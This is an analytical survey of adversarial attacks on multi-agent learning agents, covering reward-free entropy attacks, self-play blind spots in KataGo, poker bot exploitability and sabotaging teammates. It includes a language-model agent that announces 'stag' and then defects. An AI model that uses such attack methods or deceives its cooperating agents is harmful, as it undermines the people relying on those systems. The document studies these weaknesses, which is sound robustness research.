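The same four researchers reached $\sqrt{K}$ regret against every opponent in Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, but their algorithm is not computationally efficient. Their paper also gives an example of old experience misleading a learner. In it, a learner passes through a certain state in each of a million rounds. The opponent makes the state harmless for the first 990,000 rounds, then takes one point from the learner there in each of the last 10,000. A running average over all rounds never rises above 0.01, so the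 part of the algorithm that decides whether to enter the state counts a total loss of less than 100 points over those last 10,000 rounds, when the real loss is 10,000.

Forgetting old rounds sooner would reduce this lag but leave the learner less data for telling similar actions apart. If it remembers about $W$ rounds, it loses about $W$ points to slow adaptation and about $K/\sqrt{W}$ to noise. These losses are equal at $W = K^{2/3}$, which is 10,000 rounds here, and the learner again loses about 10,000 points. A learner that doesn't know whether its opponent will change can't avoid both losses just by choosing a better memory length.

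### Losing every game

An opponent that nearly always wins leaves the learner with little to compare. Suppose that a learner wins 1% of its games, gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and updates its policy after every 16 games. The chance that it loses all 16 is

$$0.99^{16} \approx 0.85.$$

If the algorithm scores each game against the average of its batch, all 16 losses score zero and the update does nothing. The learner may have played some of those games much better than others, but a reward that records only the result does not reflect this.

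*RAGEN-2* (2026), which studies language-model agents, proves a general version. If the algorithm makes $G$ attempts at the same task, the ratio of signal to noise in its gradient estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{G}\;\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R)}}{\sigma},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(R)$ is the variance of the reward between attempts and $\sigma$ measures the noise. A win-or-lose reward with win rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a win rate of 50% and 0.0099 at 1%. For the same noise, the upper limit is therefore five times lower at 1%. It is just as low at 99%, so a learner that beats everyone it meets has almost as little to learn from as one that always loses.

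A dominant opponent also shrinks the difference in win rate between good and bad moves. Suppose a better opening triples the learner's odds of winning. Against an equal opponent, it raises the win rate from 50% to 75%, and 28 games with each opening are enough for the difference to reach two standard errors. Against an opponent that wins 99% of the time, it raises the win rate from 1% to just under 3%, and the same test takes about 400 games with each opening.

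Attackers also have this problem, which is why the adversary that beat KataGo first trained against an early, weak snapshot. A developer may face the same difficulty when training a victim against a very strong attacker. Intermediate rewards can help, but an attacker may collect them without hurting its victim, as the StarCraft II attacks showed.

### An attack that never sees the victim's reward

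The attackers in earlier sections all learned from the result of the game or from the victim's rewards. An outsider may have neither, since it need not know what the victim's developer chose to reward. Fujimoto, Doster and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Free Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained attackers only on how the victim behaves. Their attacker seeks states in which the victim's policy has high entropy, meaning that it spreads its probability over many actions. If $p_i$ is the probability of action $i$, the usual (Shannon) entropy is

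$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Their board-game attackers used a variant, Rényi entropy of order 0.5, which gives more weight to unlikely actions:

$$H_{0.5} = 2\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i}.$$

Both are zero when the victim always takes the same action and reach their maximum when all actions are equally likely.

Fujimoto and colleagues argue that a useful policy usually has to be decisive. A self-driving car surrounded by people should not give "stop" and "go" the same probability. As a player gets close to winning a board game, fewer moves lead to the quickest win. An attacker that keeps the victim's entropy high might therefore keep the victim away from positions where it is sure to win.

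The full attack has three stages:

1. *Exploration.* The attacker plays against the frozen victim and earns reward for the entropy of its own policy, so it learns to behave in varied ways and reach many different states.
2. *Recording.* It plays on with this policy and stores 100,000 transitions from one state to the next. It also records a million of the victim's actions and counts how often the victim chose each one in each state. The counts give an estimate of the victim's entropy there.
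3. *Planning.* It trains a new policy on the stored data without playing any more games. The reward in each state is the victim's estimated entropy, or −1 if the attacker never saw the victim act there.

To judge whether an attack does harm even when the victim still wins, Fujimoto and colleagues use the length of the game. Their justification is a theorem about two-player games with alternating turns, no chance and no reward before the end. Suppose that a win is worth 1, later rewards are discounted by $\gamma$, and the victim has the optimal value function and always follows it to a win. One move before winning, its value is $\gamma$. Two moves before, it is $\gamma$ times that, or $\gamma^2$, and so on back through the game. With $n$ moves to go,

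$$V = \gamma^n, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \log_\gamma V.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a value of 0.90 means the victim is about 10 moves from winning, and a value of 0.81 means it is about 21 moves away. An attacker that lowers the value from 0.90 to 0.81 has therefore delayed the victim's win by about 11 moves.

The theorem covers only games that the victim wins, because a loss gives the victim a negative value, whose logarithm is undefined. Discounting also makes a late win worth less than an early one by definition, although in most board games the two count the same.

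### Mixed results in two board games

In their first tests, Fujimoto and colleagues trained attackers over 100,000 games and let them read the victim's policy directly. The games were Breakthrough, in which each player tries to get a piece to the far side of the board, and Havannah, in which each tries to link stones into one of several winning shapes. The table compares attackers with four different rewards. All figures are approximate averages over ten attackers.

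| What the attacker's reward favours | Breakthrough: wins | Breakthrough: moves per game | Havannah: wins | Havannah: moves per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | 0% | 21 | 40% | 70 |
| Low victim value | 40% | 90 | 40% | 70 |
| Long games | just under 20% | just over 90 | 40% | 70 |
| High victim entropy | 0% | more than 21 | 50% | 64 |

In Breakthrough, the entropy attacker made games longer but never learned to win. In Havannah, it won slightly more often than the other attackers and its games were shorter, perhaps because a losing victim loses quickly. Judged by game length alone, the Havannah attack would seem to help the victim.

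With the complete three-stage attack, the attacker that planned for entropy won nearly 100% of games in Breakthrough. An attacker trained on the same kind of data but rewarded for winning won about 40%, and one with random rewards won about 10%. In Havannah, all three did equally well, so knowing the victim's entropy brought no benefit.

Fujimoto and colleagues say they have no clear explanation for the Breakthrough result. They suggest that entropy is a useful signal when rewards are sparse, because the attacker had won less than 1% of the recorded games. An attacker that learns from wins therefore has very few examples, whereas entropy can be calculated for every recorded state. This is another case of the saturation problem, which the attacker avoids here by using a denser reward.

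That explanation is hard to square with the first round of tests, in which an attacker with the same aim could read the victim's policy exactly and still won almost no games of Breakthrough. Estimating the entropy from counts should have made the attack weaker. The attackers' planning also differed in more than the choice of reward. The entropy attacker used a discount factor of 0.5, while the other two used 0.9. At 0.5, entropy five moves ahead counted for only 3% of its full value. The entropy attacker also had a penalty for unrecorded states, which fits only the entropy reward and would have kept it close to familiar play. Either difference might have contributed to the win rate.

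The counts may not have measured indecision. The board-game agents had ε-greedy policies, which play the move with the highest predicted return except for a fixed share of random moves. If the victims played this way while the attacker was recording, their true entropy in any state depended only on the number of legal moves and the share of random ones. The estimated entropy would also be zero in any state the attacker saw only once, because it had recorded only one action there. The attacker's reward would then have depended partly on how many moves the victim could make and how often the state had come up.

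The victims were also modest players. Each had trained on 500,000 games against opponents that moved at random, after self-play had failed to produce an agent that won consistently. Littman's first soccer player had also trained against a random opponent, and it lost every game against its challenger that didn't end in a draw. Fujimoto and colleagues call the Breakthrough victim strong because ordinary attackers hardly ever beat it, but those attackers may have been weak.

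### An intruder in a team

The third test used cooperative navigation, in which three agents must spread out over a set of landmarks without colliding. Fujimoto and colleagues trained a team with MADDPG, ran it for 500 time steps, and then replaced one member with an attacker. A control team kept its original members. An attacker trained to lower one teammate's value reduced the group's reward, which settled at about −14. With an attacker trained to raise that teammate's entropy, the reward kept falling and became more variable.

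In this comparison, the team did worse with an attacker in it, but replacing a useful member with anything else would do some harm. The experiment lacked the kind of control that made the robot experiments informative, in which the replacement acts randomly or stays still.

The definition of the attack raises a further doubt. In the published pseudocode, the attacker's reward is the entropy of the victim's network when it is given the attacker's observation instead of the victim's own. The attacker could therefore score well by moving to a place where the victim's network would be undecided, even if the victim itself was elsewhere and unaffected. The group reward might also fall steadily if the attacker kept travelling away from the landmarks. The loss would then come largely from the attacker no longer doing its task, and the paper has no test to distinguish this from the effect of a confused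 victim.

### Does high entropy mean that reward no longer separates the actions?

Indecision in a frozen victim is a weakness only when it comes from wrongly predicting similar returns for very different actions. A victim can also be undecided because several actions really are equally good. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard exception to the idea that indecision is bad, as Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge, because the safest policy in that game is the one with the highest entropy.

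Their first round of board-game tests could not separate the two cases. The victims predicted a return $Q_i$ for each move, and Fujimoto and colleagues turned these predictions into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{Q_i}}{\sum_j e^{Q_j}}.$$

Adding the same number to every $Q_i$ doesn't change these probabilities. So for a given number of moves, the victim's entropy is the same whether all its moves are expected to win or all are expected to lose.

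The measure also falls only slightly when one move is clearly best. Suppose a position has 20 legal moves, with a predicted return of 1 for the single winning move and −1 for each of the 19 losing moves. The softmax gives the winning move a probability of only 28%, and the Rényi entropy is 96% of its maximum, yet a victim that plays its highest-valued move would choose the winning move every time. An attacker that maximises this quantity therefore mostly seeks positions with many legal moves.

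Even a better measure of indecision would not be enough to predict failure, because harm depends on whether the victim's predictions are right. If two actions have nearly equal predicted returns and the predictions are accurate, it hardly matters which one the victim takes, so high entropy need not lead to failure. A victim can also be badly wrong without being undecided. KataGo, for example, estimated its chance of winning at above 99% when its ring was about to die.

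A direct test would take the positions that the attacker reaches, force the victim to try each available action, and play the game out from there. If the returns differed widely between actions but the victim's predictions did not, the attack would have found a blind spot. Jiang and colleagues' search for critical states comes close to this test, but it needs the victim's return, which a reward-free attacker doesn't have.

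## Why does self-play leave these weaknesses in place?

The simulated robots and KataGo all learned by some form of self-play, in which an agent trains against current or past copies of itself. The copies play to win and improve as the agent does, so they can expose its weaknesses and force it to correct them. Wang and colleagues think this happens with exploits that are easy to find, but KataGo played more than 50 million training games without learning to protect its rings.

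### What an equilibrium guarantees

In theory, self-play should lead to a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies such that neither player can gain by changing its own policy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives a player the same expected return $v$, called the value of the game. If $J(\pi^*, o)$ is the expected return of an equilibrium policy $\pi^*$ against an opponent $o$, then

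$$J(\pi^*, o) \ge v \quad \text{for every opponent } o.$$

No opponent can push the return of $\pi^*$ below $v$, because the opponent's half of the equilibrium is already a best response to $\pi^*$. If some other opponent could, the equilibrium opponent would gain by copying it. An opponent that acts at random is one more $o$, so it can't do better against $\pi^*$ than the equilibrium opponent does.

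The cautious version of the invented runner, which swerves in one race out of nine, follows such a policy. It wins $\tfrac19 \times 0.9 + \tfrac89 \times 0.6 = 0.633$ of its races against an upright blocker and $\tfrac19 \times 0.1 + \tfrac89 \times 0.7 = 0.633$ against a prone one. The runner that always swerves wins only 0.1 of its races in its worst case, against a prone blocker, so its exploitability is $0.633 - 0.1 = 0.533$.

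A runner can also win more often against its usual opponents if it accepts a lower win rate in the worst case. If it swerves with probability $q$, where $q$ is at least 1/9, it wins $0.601 + 0.291q$ of its races against the usual opponents and $0.7 - 0.6q$ against the worst-case opponent, a blocker that always lies down. Raising $q$ by 0.1 therefore gives the runner about 3 more wins per 100 races against the usual opponents and 6 fewer per 100 against that blocker.

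An equilibrium policy also need not exploit a weak opponent, and its guarantee covers only two-player zero-sum games.

### The latest policy goes round in circles

Suppose an agent learning rock-paper-scissors always switches to the best response to its latest version. It starts with rock, then changes to paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the previous one every time, which looks like steady progress, but loses every game to the next. The runner and blocker would cycle in the same way: the blocker lies down because the runner swerves, the runner starts going straight, the blocker stands up again, and the runner goes back to swerving.

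*Fictitious play*, a method from 1951, trains each new version against an opponent that picks one of the earlier versions at random before each game. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that starts with rock and keeps its current move whenever two are equally good will choose rock once, paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times, and so on. Its latest version always plays a single move, so it loses every game to an opponent that plays the right reply. The random mix of all its versions becomes harder to exploit as training continues. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, the best opponent gains 0.3 points a game against the mix after 10 rounds, 0.16 after 31 and about 0.008 after 10,000.

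In two-player zero-sum games, the exploitability of this average always shrinks towards zero. Ordinary self-play has no such guarantee. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that some algorithms cannot represent a policy that mixes its moves, and that policy-gradient methods can, but generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically.

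Large systems tend to use only part of fictitious play. OpenAI Five, a program for the five-a-side video game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this similar in spirit to fictitious play but note that they use the latest policy, not the average. The convergence proof therefore does not apply. Meeting its conditions would take a lot of computation, because every round of fictitious play requires a best response, and finding one in a large game is a whole reinforcement learning problem.

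Circling of this kind cannot be the full explanation for Go. Rock-paper-scissors rewards randomness because both players move at once. Go players take turns and see the whole board, so some completely predictable policy is as safe as any other. KataGo needed to evaluate rings correctly rather than randomise its moves.

### Situations that copies never create

A safe policy must respond adequately to every situation an opponent can create, but self-play trains it only on situations that arise between copies of itself. Suppose a trap takes five moves, each of which a copy would choose 1% of the time. The trap arises in about one game in ten billion, so even in 50 million training games there is only a 1 in 200 chance that it appears.

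The copies also share their mistakes. To learn to defend a ring, KataGo would need an opponent that attacks rings. But its opponent uses the same network, which evaluates the ring as safe, so attacking it looks like a waste of moves. Because neither side exploits the error, training probably doesn't correct it. An adversary trained separately from random weights doesn't inherit the error.

Training can also stall in a *local equilibrium*, where neither player gains from a small change to its network, although a large change would win. Suppose the invented blocker can lean at any angle. Against a runner that always swerves, it wins 10% of races upright and 90% lying down, but only 2% leaning halfway, because it is off balance. Gradient methods make small changes, and every small lean makes an upright blocker worse, so it stays upright. Training then gives the runner no incentive to stop swerving.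 A developer watching the training scores could not tell this from a true equilibrium.

### Does strong play become transitive?

One theory suggests that such problems should fade as players improve. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) pictures a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height is strength and width is the number of similarly strong strategies that beat one another in cycles. The shape is wide in the middle and narrow at the upper tip, so among the strongest strategies the better one should nearly always win.

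Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the middle is enormous. In Go, each player can convey at least 1,000 bits of information through its moves before the result is settled. Two players could therefore use their early moves to announce which strategy each is following, then play out the result that a table assigns to that pair. Since the table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, Go has a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Even noughts and crosses allows every possible pattern of wins and losses among 47 strategies. No sensible player would use these strategies, and Czarnecki and colleagues place them well below the tip.

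The proof doesn't show how narrow the tip is, so the evidence for that is empirical. Czarnecki and colleagues found the expected shape in samples of strategies from nine games. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same shape in more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, where cycles were most prominent among players with middling ratings.

The shape determines how many opponents an agent needs in training. Czarnecki and colleagues study a simplified game made of layers, in which every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Training is guaranteed to converge if each new strategy has to beat every member of a stored population and that population is at least as large as the lowest layer it occupies. A handful of opponents might be enough near the tip, but no population would be large enough for a layer of $2^{1000}$ strategies.

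The Go attack appears to contradict the theory directly, since the theory predicts little non-transitivity at KataGo's level of play. KataGo beats human professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the cyclic adversary, yet the adversary beats KataGo. Wang and colleagues present this as significant non-transitivity.

A defender of the theory can reply that KataGo isn't near the tip. In a game without draws, a perfect player that takes each colour equally often wins at least half its games. KataGo with 4,096 visits won 2.7% of its games against the adversary, so if the colours were evenly split, it won at least 47 fewer games per hundred than a perfect player would. Its rating measures how well it does against ordinary opponents, not how close it is to perfect play. Czarnecki and colleagues also warned that training can find very weak strategies that happen to beat the required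 opponents, and cited exploits that people had found in OpenAI Five.

This reply preserves the theory but makes it much less reassuring. If a program can be far better than any human and still sit in the wide part of the spinning top, the narrow tip offers no protection to programs that anyone can build today. Samples of ordinary play do not settle the matter either. Xiangqi players on a website do not spend months learning to beat one frozen opponent, so a collection of their games would not contain anything like the cyclic adversary. Play probably does become transitive close enough to perfection, since a perfect policy is safe against everyone, but a high rating is poor evidence that a program is that close.

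### When people went looking for weaknesses

In August 2017, OpenAI presented a bot that had learned a one-on-one version of Dota 2 entirely by self-play. According to OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), the bot had gone undefeated for a week against many top professionals, including the world's best player of that version. OpenAI then invited visitors at a tournament to beat it in any way they liked.

Players fought the bot in more than 1,000 games, and OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* describes three methods that beat it. In the strangest, the player repeatedly lured the computer-controlled soldiers that march towards each base into a chase. Dozens ended up trailing the player around the map, and the bot eventually lost its defensive tower by attrition. Another was to buy two items that made the player much faster than the bot at the start. The third was an early attack that only very good players could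 carry out, so it relied more on skill than on odd behaviour. OpenAI concluded that the bot could still be "confused in situations very different from what it's seen".

OpenAI Five did much better in a similar test. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions 2–0, and a few days later OpenAI opened it to the public for four days, partly to see whether creative or unfamiliar play could consistently exploit it. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams, losing 42 games to 29 of them. Berner and colleagues counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins, but without them its win rate was still 99.0%.

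Berner and colleagues had randomised many features of the training games, such as the characters in play and the items they bought, because they considered variety necessary for robustness against humans. This may explain some of the improvement over 2017. The public also had only four days and no copy of the program to train against, so this was a much weaker test than the attack on KataGo. Berner and colleagues don't report how the 29 teams won, so the program's losses aren't evidence that unusual play can beat it.

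A world title is weak evidence that an agent is hard to exploit, as another result from the same project shows. OpenAI trained a second agent from scratch with the final version of its code, using about a fifth as much computing, and this agent beat OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games. Its win rate was higher than the cyclic adversary's against KataGo with 4,096 visits, but the second agent was probably just a better player. Finding ordinary opponents who beat an attacker, as amateurs did in Go, helps show that the attacker exploits a particular weakness.

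DeepMind's program AlphaStar, introduced in *AlphaStar* (2019), played the strategy game StarCraft II. In December 2018 it won five games against the professional TLO and five against a stronger one, MaNa, according to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. MaNa won a live match on 24 January 2019. The program had relied on a large army of one unit, the Stalker. MaNa scouted this carefully and answered with another unit, the Immortal, according to a report on a StarCraft site, *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019).

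This single game is weak evidence. The live match used a new agent with a more restricted view of the map, so MaNa may have beaten a weaker player. Commenters on the report disagreed about what decided the game. One argued that the agent had responded to MaNa's repeated raids in exactly the same way each time, while another said that MaNa did not credit the raids with his win. The program had also benefited from being unfamiliar to its opponents. TLO, quoted in Fortune (2019), said it was hard to face an opponent so unlike a human without previous experience of it.

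DeepMind regarded cycles as a problem in StarCraft. A diagram by DeepMind (2019) shows Stalkers, Immortals and a third unit whose matchups work like rock-paper-scissors. In the diagram, an agent trained by self-play forgets how to beat an earlier strategy while it learns to beat the current one.

### Unexpected bets in poker

Poker provides a cleaner test, because researchers can measure how much a program loses to a single kind of unfamiliar behaviour. In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players hold hidden cards and can bet almost any amount. The game has more than $10^{160}$ decision points, so the leading programs of 2016 solved a smaller version that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes, such as the size of the pot. They used counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a self-play method whose average strategy converges to an equilibrium of the smaller game. When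 an opponent bet some other amount, the program treated it as the most similar bet in the smaller game.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested no-limit poker programs with a simple attacker called local best response. The attacker can look up how likely the program is to take each action with each possible hand, and it uses this to work out the probability of each hand from the actions it sees. It then chooses the best action, assuming that nobody bets again.

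For example, suppose the pot is 100 chips and the attacker has a 45% chance of winning. Checking is worth 45 chips. If it bets 100, the program will fold half of its possible hands, and the attacker would beat the other half 35% of the time. The bet is then worth

$$0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times (0.35 \times 200 - 0.65 \times 100) = 52.5$$

chips, so the attacker bets. Since it plays by the rules, its average winnings can never exceed those of the worst possible opponent. They are a lower bound on exploitability.

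The table gives these winnings in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of two forced opening bets) per hand. The attacker made its choices only in the last two betting rounds. In the middle column it could make only the kinds of bet that the programs almost always knew, and in the last column it could choose among 56 options. The results for DeepStack come from *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017).

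| Program | Familiar bets | 56 betting options |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2014) | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 (2016) | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Full Cards | −536 | 2,403 |
| DeepStack | −383 | −775 |

A player who folds every hand loses 750, so the first three programs would have lost far less by doing that. The top programs of 2016 finished within 24 of one another in their competition, and those results did not reveal flaws this large.

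Most of these three programs' losses came from grouping hands, since they lost heavily even against familiar bets. Full Cards, which distinguishes every hand but includes only a few bet sizes, isolates the effect of unfamiliar bets. The attacker lost to it when using only familiar bet sizes, but won 2,403 when it could use other sizes too. Randomly mapping each unexpected bet to one of several familiar ones reduced the attacker's winnings only to 1,981.

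The attacker's timing also mattered. When the attacker used the 56 options from the first round onwards, it won only 574 from Hyperborean, because it made large bets before it had learned much about its opponent's hand. As with the robots on the ground, unfamiliar behaviour does much more damage when somebody has chosen it carefully.

DeepStack avoids translating bets. Each time it acts, it computes a new strategy from the actual state of the game, including the exact size of the pot. To stay consistent with its earlier play, it tracks the probability that it would hold each possible hand, given how it has played, and an upper limit on what the opponent could expect to win with each hand. It looks a few actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate values beyond that point.

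Moravčík and colleagues trained DeepStack's network on millions of randomly generated poker situations, to cover much more than those that arise in good play. This addresses the coverage problem. DeepStack beat a group of 33 professionals by an average of 0.486 big blinds per hand over 44,852 hands.

The search in DeepStack helps because an unexpected bet no longer gives it the wrong description of the game. It would not remove an error in the value network any more than KataGo's search did. Moravčík and colleagues prove that, with a full set of actions in the look-ahead, DeepStack's exploitability is below

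$$k_1\epsilon + \frac{k_2}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $\epsilon$ bounds the network's error, $T$ is the number of solving steps, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the game. More computing shrinks the second term and leaves the first untouched. (The real program considers only a few bets of its own, so even this bound doesn't strictly apply.)

A negative score for the attacker doesn't prove that a policy is safe either. The attacker lost 536 to Full Cards when using familiar bets, but Lisý and Bowling calculated that a true best response limited to the same bets would have won 90. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that DeepStack may likewise have flaws that an attacker looking one action ahead cannot find.

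### Exact measurements in larger games

Researchers can compute exploitability exactly if a game is small enough. Until recently, they mostly did so in games with at most tens of thousands of distinct situations for a player to face. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that handles five games with between 6 and 27 million. Four are versions of noughts and crosses or the board game Hex in which players can't see each other's moves, and the fifth is Liar's Dice. The measure averages over the two seats:

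$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1', \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1, \pi_2')}{2}$$

Here $J$ is the first player's expected return, and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the trained policies for the two seats. A score of 1 means the worst-case opponent wins every game from either seat, and 0 means it can only break even.

In a comparison of seven algorithms over 7,000 training runs, three general policy-gradient methods did best, including PPO, the algorithm behind most of the attacks on robots. This went against the common belief that plain self-play fails in games with hidden information and that methods based on fictitious play or similar ideas are necessary. The method that Lanctot and colleagues proposed in 2017, which trains best responses to mixtures of earlier policies, had a median score of 0.99 or 1 across its settings in each of the four board games.

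Plain self-play may have looked worse because researchers used the wrong settings. Policy-gradient methods usually include a bonus for high policy entropy. Popular libraries give this bonus a weight between 0 and 0.01 by default, but Rudolph and colleagues got the lowest average exploitability with weights between 0.05 and 0.2.

One of the successful algorithms, magnetic mirror descent, shows how the bonus can stop the cycling. Each update chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

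$$\mathbb{E}_{A \sim \pi}[q(A)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_t),$$

where $q(A)$ is the expected return of action $A$, $\pi_t$ is the current policy and $\eta$ is the step size. The middle term pulls the policy towards a reference policy $\rho$. If $\rho$ makes all actions equally likely, this term acts as an entropy bonus with weight $\alpha$.

In rock-paper-scissors with $\eta = 0.1$, a policy that starts very close to the even mix of moves circles it and drifts outwards if there is no bonus. After 1,000 updates it is about five times as far away as it started. With $\alpha = 0.01$ it still drifts to about twice the starting distance, but with $\alpha = 0.05$ it spirals inwards and ends up 28 times closer. Rock-paper-scissors is a favourable case for the method because the even mix is the game's equilibrium. The invented runner should swerve only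 one time in nine, so a strong pull towards half and half would make the runner easier to exploit.

Rudolph and colleagues stress that they tested only five games, four of them rather similar, and only one version of each rival method. The methods that did best could still be exploited. After 10 million steps, magnetic mirror descent had an exploitability of about 0.14 in one version of noughts and crosses and 0.20 in one version of Hex, both on a three-by-three board. Nobody can compute exploitability for Go, which has around $10^{172}$ possible states, and a trained adversary gives only a lower bound.

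## What happens when the other agent is a teammate or another road user?

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent. A policy that depends on a teammate has no comparable guarantee. If two people have to lift a table together and one refuses, the table stays where it is, however well the other lifts. Every lifting policy therefore has a worst-case return of zero, so good and bad lifters score the same under the minimax criterion.

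Computer scientists call a member like this *Byzantine*. It keeps acting and appears to function normally, so it is harder to notice than a member that stops working. The cause may be a malfunction, a hijacking or a deliberate departure from the plan, according to *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026).

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), groups of language models play a stag hunt, a game in which hunting stag pays best but only if everybody does it, while anyone can catch a hare alone. One agent announces "stag" in every round and then always hunts hare. Nearly all the others hunt stag in the first round, but far fewer do from the second round on, and with one such agent in the group the rate settles at around 30–40%. The others' mistake is to keep hunting stag when they could catch a hare, since no policy of theirs could have caught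 the stag.

### Avoidable and unavoidable losses

This distinction can be written down. Suppose that a policy $\pi$ trained with a partner $o^*$ and now meets a different agent $o$. The drop in its return has two parts:

$$J(\pi,o^*) - J(\pi,o) = \underbrace{J(\pi,o^*) - \max_{\pi'} J(\pi',o)}_{\text{unavoidable}} + \underbrace{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi',o) - J(\pi,o)}_{\text{avoidable}}$$

The avoidable part is the extra reward a better policy would have earned with the same agent $o$, and it is never negative. The sign of the unavoidable part depends on the game. If $\pi$ and $o^*$ are the best possible team, no policy can do better with a new partner, so the unavoidable part is zero or more. If they are an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, it is zero or less, because $\pi$ earns at least its equilibrium reward against any opponent.

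An unfamiliar agent that plays badly therefore tends to help its opponents and hurt its teammates. This is probably the main reason random movement harms teams so much, even though it hardly affected the runner in You Shall Not Pass.

### One bad unit out of five

*On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) describes an early experiment using a small StarCraft II battle, in which five units, each with its own policy, fight five computer-controlled units of the same types. The researchers took control of one unit, left the other four policies unchanged, and played 500 games with each way of choosing that unit's actions.

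| How the captured unit chooses | Team's wins | Mean team reward |
|---|---|---|
| Its normal policy | 99.8% | 20.00 |
| At random | 3.4% | 11.10 |
| The action its own network rates lowest | 1.0% | 10.52 |
| A policy trained to minimise the team's reward | 0% | 9.39 |

Random actions by the captured unit destroy 84% as much reward as the trained saboteur does. The saboteur leaves its team at once, hides until the others are nearly beaten, and then walks towards the enemy to die as well. It occasionally lures teammates away too. Lin and colleagues also tested changing only what the captured unit observed, so that its own network produced the harmful actions, and the team again lost every game.

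In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) mention a similar finding from their experiments, where making one team member act at random could severely increase the failure rate. They give no figures for this, so Lin and colleagues' table is better evidence.

What the table lacks is a row for a team with the fifth unit missing. Lanchester's square law, an old model of combat, suggests that this row might look bad too. In the model, each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still fighting. Four units against five equal ones lose, with

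$$\sqrt{5^2 - 4^2} = 3$$

enemies left standing. To break even, each of the four would have to fight $25/16$, or about 1.56, times as well as an enemy unit. StarCraft is more complicated than this, and the trained units clearly do fight better than the computer's. Still, the loss of one fighter might turn near-certain victory into near-certain defeat without the other four making a single mistake. The collapse from 99.8% to 3.4% shows that the team depends on all its members. It doesn't show that odd behaviour confused anybody.

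Language-model agents can suffer similar damage from crude sabotage. In Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues' *DecArena* (2026), agents pass requests through a network to find the tools for a task. The success rate fell from 53.7% to 22.5% when one agent sent requests to the least promising neighbour, to 13.5% when two did, and to 3.2% when three did. The saboteurs followed a set rule, so they were not adversarial policies.

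### Leading the others astray

A hostile teammate might change what the rest of the team does as well as withhold its own help. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, trained one team member to do this. The attacker has no access to the victims' networks or rewards, but during training it observes the full state of the game and receives its own reward when the team does badly. A separate network learns to predict each victim's next action from what has happened so far.

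The attack needs a measure of influence. One candidate is the mutual information between the attacker's action $a_\alpha$ and a victim's next action $a_\nu$. Leaving out the state and the other victims' actions, it is

$$I(a_\alpha; a_\nu) = H(a_\nu) - H(a_\nu \mid a_\alpha),$$

where $H$ is entropy. An attacker can raise this number by making the victim's behaviour more varied, which increases $H(a_\nu)$. It can also fit its own actions to whatever the victim was going to do anyway. That lowers $H(a_\nu \mid a_\alpha)$, because the attacker's action now predicts the victim's, but it harms nobody. Li and colleagues therefore drop $H(a_\nu \mid a_\alpha)$ from the measure. When they put it back in one simulated robot task, the attack did worse than Gleave and colleagues' plain method.

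Varied behaviour is not necessarily bad, as the entropy attacks on board-game players showed. So Li and colleagues also train a second agent, which proposes an action for each victim at every step and learns which actions would hurt the team most in the long run. The attacker gets a bonus for moving the victims' predicted actions towards these proposals. The attacker needs the second agent only during training.

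Li and colleagues compared this attack with four others on 12 simulated tasks. Six were StarCraft battles, and in the other six, several agents each controlled some of the joints of one robot. Their attack was the strongest in ten of the 12. They report the attacker's reward instead of the team's win rate, so their results can't be compared with those in Lin and colleagues' table. But every attack took over the same team member, so losing that member can't explain why one attack did more damage than another.

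The victims' own mistakes are more informative. In a battle of ten units against eleven, the attacker split its nine teammates into two groups, and one group met the whole enemy force before the other arrived. The victims also spread their fire over many enemies. Normally they concentrate on one at a time, which reduces the enemy's firepower sooner.

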